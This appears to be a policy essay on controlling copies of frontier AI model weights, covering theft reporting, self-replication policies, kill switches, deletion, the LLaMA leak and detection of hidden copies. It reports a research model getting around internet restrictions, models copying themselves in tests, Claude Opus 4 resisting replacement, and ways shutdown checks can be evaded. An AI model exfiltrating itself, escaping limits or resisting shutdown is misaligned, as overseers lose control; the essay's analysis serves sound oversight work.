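A thief may need weeks to set up a stolen model and use it for an attack. During that time, a developer that knows about the theft may have no duty under either state's law to report it to the state, because both laws require that someone has died or been injured. Even the 24-hour deadline for emergencies doesn't clearly help, because it applies to a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent danger, and stolen weights don't count as one until somebody is hurt.

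As a partial exception, an incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that smuggled out its own weights might meet this condition before anyone was injured, but theft by a person would not.

An earlier, broader version of New York's bill, the State Senate text, would have made developers report the theft, accidental release or "escape" of weights within 72 hours if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. Developers would have had to judge that risk quickly and with little information, and might have sent in many reports that led nowhere. But a late warning could leave potential victims without a chance to prepare, which is worse than an office spending some time on false alarms.

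The EU code avoids the problem by treating any removal of weights by the model itself or an unauthorised person as a serious breach. The developer has five days to report it after learning that its model was involved. Even this may be slow for a model that spreads by itself. At the Palisade chain's pace of 54 minutes per copy, an agent could make about 130 copies in that time, one after another, if every attempt succeeded.

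The penalties differ even more than the deadlines. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company above California's $500 million revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's original fines were ten times higher, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

### Which models the laws miss

K3 probably falls outside both American laws. Under the assumptions used earlier, its pre-training took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the laws' threshold. The laws also count post-training, but to reach the threshold, Moonshot AI would have had to use more than four times as much computing power on that as on pre-training. The EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations, which K3 would exceed on the same estimate.

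The EU code has a different gap, because it exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable model has downloadable weights. The reasoning is that a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one that is already free. Each stronger open-weight release therefore removes the duty to protect some older closed models. K3's release wouldn't have exempted Claude Fable 5, which is stronger overall, but it may have exempted weaker models.

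The exemption is sensible if one model is better than the other at everything, but riskier when their strengths differ. K3's cyber results were poor, so a closed model could be weaker than K3 overall and still be better at breaking into computers. The code does not specify how to compare two such models.

### Sending weights abroad

The United States came close to directly controlling where companies could copy their models' weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of the rule dealt with chips, but it also put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while exempting open-weight models. Sending controlled weights to most countries would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies from the United States and certain allies.

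Companies had until May 15 to comply. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule would have held back American innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and damaged relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier.

The general export rules still apply. A company needs a licence to send unpublished technology to an embargoed country or to a company on the government's blacklist, and it may not knowingly help certain weapons programmes. These rules depend on who receives the technology and how they will use it, not on how capable the model is. A developer can therefore usually put copies of a closed model in a friendly country without asking permission. The later rules on chips and remote computing restrict access to the hardware for running a model, not the transfer of its weights.

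It is hard to say how much protection the withdrawn rule would have given. Thieves would have ignored the licence requirement, and a file that crosses a border in minutes is much harder to inspect than a shipment of servers. The rule would mainly have affected which data centres honest companies chose. That could still have improved security, because weights are easier to guard at fewer sites.

### The recipe and imitations

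Training code and data have much weaker protection than model weights. The weight-security duties in California and New York don't cover them. Stealing them is illegal under ordinary trade-secret law, but neither state's AI law specifically requires a developer to report the theft. The EU code's definition of a breach includes a model's "associated assets", which might cover training code, but the code's detailed security measures are mostly about the weights.

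RAND also left the recipe out of its study, partly because it is harder to protect. Many engineers need to know a model's structure, and one of them could leak it from memory. Training data often comes from public sources. A developer may also choose to publish its recipe, as MBZUAI did for K2-Horizon.

A rebuilt system is subject to the rules for new models. If the training run exceeds 10²⁶ operations, the builder must publish a report before or when it offers the rebuilt model to others, and a large company must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks. An exact copy needs no new report, because the model is neither new nor substantially modified. Rebuilding a system, which takes months, therefore leads to more review than copying it, which takes minutes. This makes sense for safety testing, since the rebuilt weights could behave differently, but less sense if the concern is how many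 dangerous systems exist.

Imitations can stay below the thresholds. The large distillation run estimated earlier would take about 6.2 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the American threshold. The laws also count the computing power already used on the student model, but the total for a model like K3 would still be well below the threshold.

New York's earlier bill would have counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. But its duties would have applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training such models, so a small company or a criminal group would have been exempt. The final law has no clause on distillation and classifies models only by how much computing power went into them.

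### Does running more copies require a new review?

Neither state sets a maximum number of instances. Both laws require a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and they define "deploy" as making the model available to a third party. Running more instances doesn't change the weights, so a company can go from ten instances to ten thousand without publishing another report.

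A company that uses all the copies internally has not deployed them. Its framework must still cover the decision to use a model "extensively" in-house, and a large developer must normally send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use every three months. Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could, for example, treat a thousand internal agents as ordinary research and a million as extensive use.

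The number of copies can matter even if every copy has passed the same safety test. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 hours on average to find a serious flaw in a piece of software. In a 20-hour test, it would usually find none. A thousand copies working separately would find about one every hour, which a test of a single copy would not reveal.

New York's earlier bill would have partly addressed this problem by requiring a developer's tests to consider whether someone could run the model "with increased computational resources" in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. That phrase is not in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the earlier text.

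The EU code comes closest to requiring a review when use expands. Signatories choose points for extra, lighter tests, and the code suggests defining those points by measures such as time, user access or the computing power used to run the model. Signatories must also update their risk report if they have good reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, for example because the model's use has changed materially.

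The developer decides where to put the trigger points and which changes are material. The phrase "computing power used to run the model" is also ambiguous, because more computing power could mean more copies or one copy that thinks for longer. A full review is required before a release only when the developer deliberately changes the model, and starting more identical copies doesn't change it. For its most capable models, a signatory must normally send an updated report every six months, but it can skip this if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed.

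The American export rule on remote computing comes closest to setting a numerical limit on copies. Its threshold limits computing power for Chinese-owned customers rather than the number of copies, so a customer could run many more copies of a small model than of K3 without reaching it.

### What changes when someone else holds the weights?

The American laws define a developer as someone who trained a model or began to train it. A company that buys finished weights and runs them unchanged hasn't trained the model, so most of the laws' duties don't apply to it. The earlier New York bill would have transferred the seller's responsibilities to anyone who bought all the rights to a model.

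The final version keeps only a small part of this idea. A large developer must file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes. The statement lists the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. Filing it does not require new safety tests or proof that the buyer can keep the weights secure.

In the EU, a company that modifies a model can become responsible for the modified version, but the EU's code of practice says its transparency duties should be limited to the modification. Someone who runs an exact copy hasn't modified the model. Until the weights are released, the original developer's register should still include the places where other companies store them. This gives the developer a reason to track its partners' copies, but it doesn't guarantee a new review before a partner receives one.

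A new holder can change the risk considerably, even with identical weights. The first developer may screen users, watch for misuse and limit what its agents can access. These protections are part of the system around the model, so copying the weights does not copy them. A review of the original system would therefore provide little evidence of how safely the new holder will run its copy.

### Self-copying

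The clearest proposal for a ban came from a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. Chinese and Western scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed a non-binding statement on "red lines" that AI development should not cross. One red line was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

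The red line's wording is strict because it covers what a system is able to do. In the Palisade tests, people approved the copying by telling the model to do it, but they didn't help with the steps. A model that can complete those steps alone could probably also do so without approval if something led it to try. Read literally, the red line would therefore rule out some models that anyone can already download.

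Several companies initially took a similar view. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies on dangerous abilities and gives autonomous replication as an example of the thresholds they have used. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, made autonomous replication a trigger for the stricter safeguards of ASL-3. The 2024 version, as Air and colleagues recount, made it a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing and faster preparation instead of requiring those safeguards. Anthropic dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

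OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it moved self-replication from its list of tracked abilities to a list of research topics. Tracked abilities can delay a release. OpenAI says the research topics could lead to severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking, which include a plausible and measurable path to such harm.

A reasonable argument for these changes is that copying files and starting a server is not very dangerous in itself. Qwen3.6-27B can do it, and few people would consider that model a catastrophic risk. What the copies can do once they are running matters more, and companies test separately for dangerous abilities such as hacking and weapons knowledge. Dropping the trigger also had less effect at Anthropic than it might seem, because ASL-3 protections should still cover its models, according to Mowshowitz.

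The argument's weakness is that copying makes other failures harder to correct. A developer can switch off a misbehaving model that runs only on its own servers, but if the model has set up copies elsewhere, the developer has to find every one. The timing is also uncomfortable, because Anthropic removed the threshold in the same month that it released Claude Opus 4.6, which later had the highest success rate in Palisade's copying tests.

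The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists self-replication among the abilities that can create systemic risk and among the possible causes of "loss of control", a risk that every signatory has to assess. A developer that finds the risk unacceptable may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. Each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but has to justify them to the AI Office.

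Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Company policies usually call for stronger safeguards when a system has a dangerous ability, but a ban like this would prohibit developers from building the system, however well they guarded it. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would make today's AI illegal.

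### How tight should control be?

The case for strict control is that theft is hard to undo. RAND argues that someone with stolen weights could abuse a model almost without restraint, because the developer could no longer monitor or limit its use. Storing the weights in fewer places makes theft less likely and makes it possible to keep a complete register of those places.

Critics of tight control worry that if only three companies and their governments may run the most capable systems, they will gain an advantage over everyone else that nobody voted for. The EU code lists concentration of power among the risks that developers should consider. Even in a well-guarded company, leaders could misuse a secret copy, which is presumably why Anthropic's recommendations on insiders extend to the chief executive.

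Restrictions on copying may also weaken defence against attacks. A hospital or power company could use a strong model to find flaws in its own software before criminals do. Some of these organisations can't send sensitive data to another company's servers, so they would need a copy on their own premises. If licensing takes months and attackers already have a stolen or imitated model, the delay gives the attackers an advantage. But each local copy is also a new target, and few hospitals could reach even RAND's security level 3.

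Outside researchers often learn more from a model when they can examine its internal activity or test it without its safeguards. The EU code is meant to allow this without giving them the weights. Signatories must normally give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They can provide this access over the internet, on their own premises or on hardware they supply.

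That compromise works better for testing than for the problem of power, because the developer still selects the evaluators and can set security conditions. It does show that wider access can bring much of its benefit without wider copying. Strong protection against theft is therefore easier to justify than a cap on lawful copies. Protection mostly means expense and inconvenience for the developer, while a cap would also require someone with the authority to decide who gets a copy.

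## Can a dangerous system be withdrawn once copies exist?

A company that runs every copy of a dangerous model can stop them all quickly. It can also delete the weights, but it can't prove to outsiders that it kept no copy. Once strangers have downloaded the weights, people can only make the remaining copies harder to find and run.

Stopping an instance leaves its weights on disk, so an operator can restart it within minutes. People can delete only the copies they know about, and proving that no others exist would require checking every machine and drive that could hold one.

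### Stopping the instances

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a central system for stopping models on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company repeated the figure in its November 18 safety policy, *Managing frontier AI risk*.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how research jobs that use a model are stopped. Every job, such as an experiment or a test, gets an ID from Control Room. When the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the serving software, which checks whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a monitoring system has Control Room mark the ID as terminated, and the serving software then refuses the job's requests. This takes effect after a delay because the software briefly stores earlier permissions to cope with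 the volume of requests. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all requests.

An incident in September gave OpenAI a practical reason to build its kill switch. A research model got around its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run, which was expected to stop automatically, kept going. Staff shut it down by hand about 2.5 hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

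The 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the instruction, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide it is serious. In that time, a line running at 100 gigabits per second could move about 440 GB, more than a quarter of K3's weights. Control Room blocks further output from the model, but a copying program the model had already started might continue until something else stopped it.

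The check works only where OpenAI controls the serving software. A thief would load the weights into other software, such as vLLM, which runs models without Control Room's permission. Nothing in the weights can enforce the check. If the thief used a rented server, the developer could ask the provider to switch it off, but would first have to identify the server.

OpenAI has separate tools for taking down models it serves to the public. A developer whose model runs in a partner's data centres also depends on the partner to shut it down. Customers of a closed model have no weights to fall back on when it is withdrawn. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* that Fable became available again in early July 2026. Until then, its customers could only wait or switch to another model.

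### Deleting the weights

A system is hard to delete completely because its developer rarely has just one file. There may be backups, intermediate checkpoints, fine-tuned versions and versions with rounded weights. An ordinary delete command often removes only the record of a file's location, and the contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them. Backup systems are designed to reverse deletions, and some stop even administrators from erasing a backup before a fixed date, to protect against criminals who destroy data.

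Cloud providers usually keep several copies of each file so that a broken disk doesn't destroy it, and the customer can't see which disks hold them. A developer that deletes its weights from a provider's storage therefore has to trust the provider's account of what happened to the copies.

Withdrawing a system can be much easier if the developer has stored the weights only in encrypted form, because the developer can then destroy the key instead of hunting for every file. This makes all copies encrypted with that key unreadable, including those in forgotten backups. But a typical key is only 32 bytes long, and one surviving copy of it would make the weights readable again. Destroying the key also has no effect on weights that someone has already decrypted.

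Governments have ordered companies to destroy models for misusing personal data, but not because the models were dangerous. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the political data firm Cambridge Analytica, which had filed for bankruptcy the year before, to delete information it had collected through a Facebook app. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* notes that the order included any algorithms or equations that originated in that data.

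The FTC went further with Everalbum, which made a photo storage app called Ever. Everalbum had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition technology that it marketed to businesses under a different name. According to JOLT Digest, the FTC alleged that the company had deceived users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts.

The settlement, which became final in 2021, required Everalbum to destroy models developed "in whole or in part" from the data in question, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*. It also imposed twenty years of reporting and compliance duties. The company had to submit a compliance report after one year, and the FTC said it would make the report public, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*.

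These orders are a useful precedent because they cover both the original data and what a company made from it. A similar order against a dangerous language model would have to specify whether it included fine-tuned versions and imitations trained on the model's answers. It would also have to address the recipe, because if the developer kept that, deleting the weights would delay a second system by perhaps two to seven months.

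### Why can't a company prove that it deleted everything?

Proving that you have a file is easy. An inspector who also has the file picks a random number and asks for the hash of the number and the file together. Only someone with access to the whole file can calculate the right answer.

No corresponding test can show that a company doesn't have the file. A company that kept a copy on a drive in a safe could answer every question exactly as an honest company would. Lying in a report to a regulator carries legal risk, and an employee might expose the lie, but neither of these proves that every copy is gone.

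An inspector can sometimes prove that one particular device no longer holds the weights. In 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a way to do this for small embedded devices. The inspector sends enough random data to fill the device's entire memory, and the device has to show that it has stored all of it. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that passes has no room left for the old contents.

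Filling a 2 TB drive at 1 GB per second would take about 33 minutes. But the inspector must know the device's true capacity and prevent the device from getting help from another machine. The test also doesn't cover drives that the inspector never sees.

### Why keep a retired model?

Developers have good reasons not to delete old weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic wants to be able to make past models available again, since some users value a particular model even after a more capable one replaces it.

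Keeping a model's weights in storage costs little compared with keeping the model in service. Storing a model the size of K3 takes only a drive. Anthropic wrote that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves.

Old weights are also valuable for research. If a model has caused an accident, investigators need its original weights to find out why, because a rebuilt system would answer many questions differently. A backup also spares the developer from retraining a system it loses by mistake.

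Anthropic's other reasons concern the models themselves. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but its aversion to shutdown led to misaligned behaviour when it had no other options. Anthropic hopes that a less final form of retirement will give models less reason to act this way, but the announcement reports no test of whether it does. Anthropic's most speculative reason is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

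Before retiring a model, Anthropic interviews it and records any preferences it has about future models, but does not promise to act on them. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

If a developer keeps a dangerous model, someone could steal it or start it again. Storing an encrypted copy on a disconnected drive reduces this risk, especially if the developer splits the key so that using it requires, for example, any three of five people. Anthropic's announcement of its promise to keep models lists no exception for one that turns out to be dangerous, though a legal order to destroy a model would presumably override the promise.

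The case for keeping the weights of most retired models is strong. Keeping a single well-guarded copy of a dangerous model may be reasonable if investigators still need it, but keeping the usual backups and partners' copies is much harder to justify.

### How LLaMA got out

The best-known attempt to limit the spread of a language model's weights failed within about a week. On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with up to 65 billion weights. Researchers had to apply for access and, if approved, accept a licence that prohibited commercial use.

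In early March, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights through BitTorrent. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. At 16 bits per weight, the four models together take up about 235 GB, which a 1-gigabit home connection can download in just over half an hour.

Meta sent takedown requests to websites. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, removed a repository containing a program that downloaded the weights. This made the files somewhat harder for casual users to find, but the BitTorrent copies remained available.

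By mid-March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published llama.cpp, which could run the smaller models on a laptop, and Stanford researchers had fine-tuned the smallest one into a chatbot called Alpaca. Stanford soon took its public demo offline because of its cost and the chatbot's false statements. But it had already published the training data and code, and others built similar chatbots.

In July 2023, Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, including most businesses. After that, there was no practical reason to contain the first version. LLaMA was weak by the standards of 2026, and its leak is not known to have caused a catastrophe. The episode is limited evidence of how dangerous a leak would be, but better evidence that takedown requests achieve little.

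### Kimi K3 and the argument over open weights

Moonshot AI did not try to limit who could download K3 when it released the weights in July 2026. The model's announcement set off an industry campaign against restrictions on open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) urged American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions.

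CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports more than 70 signatories. The list kept growing, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 companies by August 2.

The signatories acknowledged that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They argued that banning open weights would still be wrong, because closed models can also fail or be misused, and defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face's experience supports their argument. When OpenAI's agents broke into the company, it investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its work as an attack.

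Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the company's website that he had never supported a ban on open-weight models, but that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He also doubts that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. He argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

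Both sides therefore accept that release is permanent, which greatly strengthens the case for testing beforehand. A developer that finds a dangerous ability after release can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it.

Modified versions make a recall even less realistic. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family by March 2026. CBS News found more than 8,000 results on the site for "abliterated", a term for models altered to stop refusing requests. Hugging Face could remove all of these pages, but anyone who had already downloaded the files would still have them.

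A government can still discourage businesses from using a model. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarised its warning that removing the models once they were established would take several years and cost billions of dollars.

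In the chairmen's foreword, however, those figures refer to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress spent $5 billion to replace. The chairmen wrote that replacing AI models can take months. That is plausible for a company that knows which models it uses, since it has to change and test software but doesn't have to visit thousands of radio towers. Finding every product that contains a renamed version of a model would take longer.

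Removing a model from honest businesses would do little about criminals or about a dangerous ability that has appeared in other models. The chairmen cite an American developer's finding in September that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Even if Anthropic had deleted every copy of Mythos Preview, attackers could still have downloaded Zhipu's model.

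### Could anyone find the hidden copies?

Brown and colleagues' watermark could help a developer identify a stolen copy, but only after the developer had obtained its weights. In 2024, Jiashu Xu and colleagues tested a different kind of mark by training 11 language models to give a fixed reply to a secret prompt, which would let an investigator recognise a model just by sending it messages.

This could expose a company that sold access to a stolen model. It would not catch a thief who ran the model privately, however many copies they ran, because investigators could not send it the prompt. Marks are also of little use for K3 because everyone downloads the same file, so a mark could identify the model but not who had copied it.

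Cloud providers could look for copies on their own machines, since they know who pays for each chip. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained certain large models. The reporting requirement covered training, so providers would not have had to report a customer who only ran a finished model.

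A rule for finding copies would need a much lower threshold than current chip controls have. The 2026 rule on remote computing, for example, leaves room for 37 copies of K3 in one data centre. Providers could report every rental of eight large-memory chips, but such rentals are common, and most would be for ordinary work. Providers might be able to recognise a particular model from its power use or network traffic, without looking at the customer's data, but this is largely untested. Reports of rentals would miss copies on privately owned hardware, and a threshold of eight chips would also miss a model like Qwen3.6-27B running on a single rented chip.

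Large clusters are easier to notice. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report clusters that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Even at the MI355X's fastest, 4-bit speed, the threshold would have been:

10²⁰ ÷ (1.01 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 9,900 chips

A cluster just below that size could run more than 1,200 copies of K3 at eight chips each. It would draw about 20 megawatts, which an electricity supplier would notice. A single copy draws about 16 kilowatts and could run in almost any commercial building. Tracking the chips from the factory might lower the threshold, but the GB300 rack in Shanghai was discovered through loan documents.

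Any fixed threshold also becomes less effective as models and chips improve. If later chips have more memory for the same calculating speed, more copies will fit below the threshold. A smaller model might match K3's abilities on fewer chips.

A treaty could let inspectors visit data centres instead of relying on what their owners report. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep occasional records of the weights they are working on. Inspectors who checked a sample of chips could then detect a large secret training run. The proposal would require changes to the chips and was not designed to find a few running copies of a system.

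Random inspections are much better at finding some copies than at finding all of them. Suppose inspectors check a random share *f* of the world's suitable servers, and that *n* hidden copies each run on a different one. If the checks never miss a copy:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

chance of finding all = *f*^*n*

If there are ten copies and inspectors check 10% of the servers, they have a 65% chance of finding at least one copy, but only a one in ten billion chance of finding all ten. Even if they checked 90% of the servers, they would find all ten only 35% of the time. A real search could do better, because finding one copy might lead inspectors to the others.

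Inspectors would also need access in every country with suitable chips. Similarly, Amodei says safety testing would have to include China to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible, since China has its own interest in preventing biological attacks. But even worldwide inspections of servers would miss weights on a disconnected drive until someone loaded them onto a machine.
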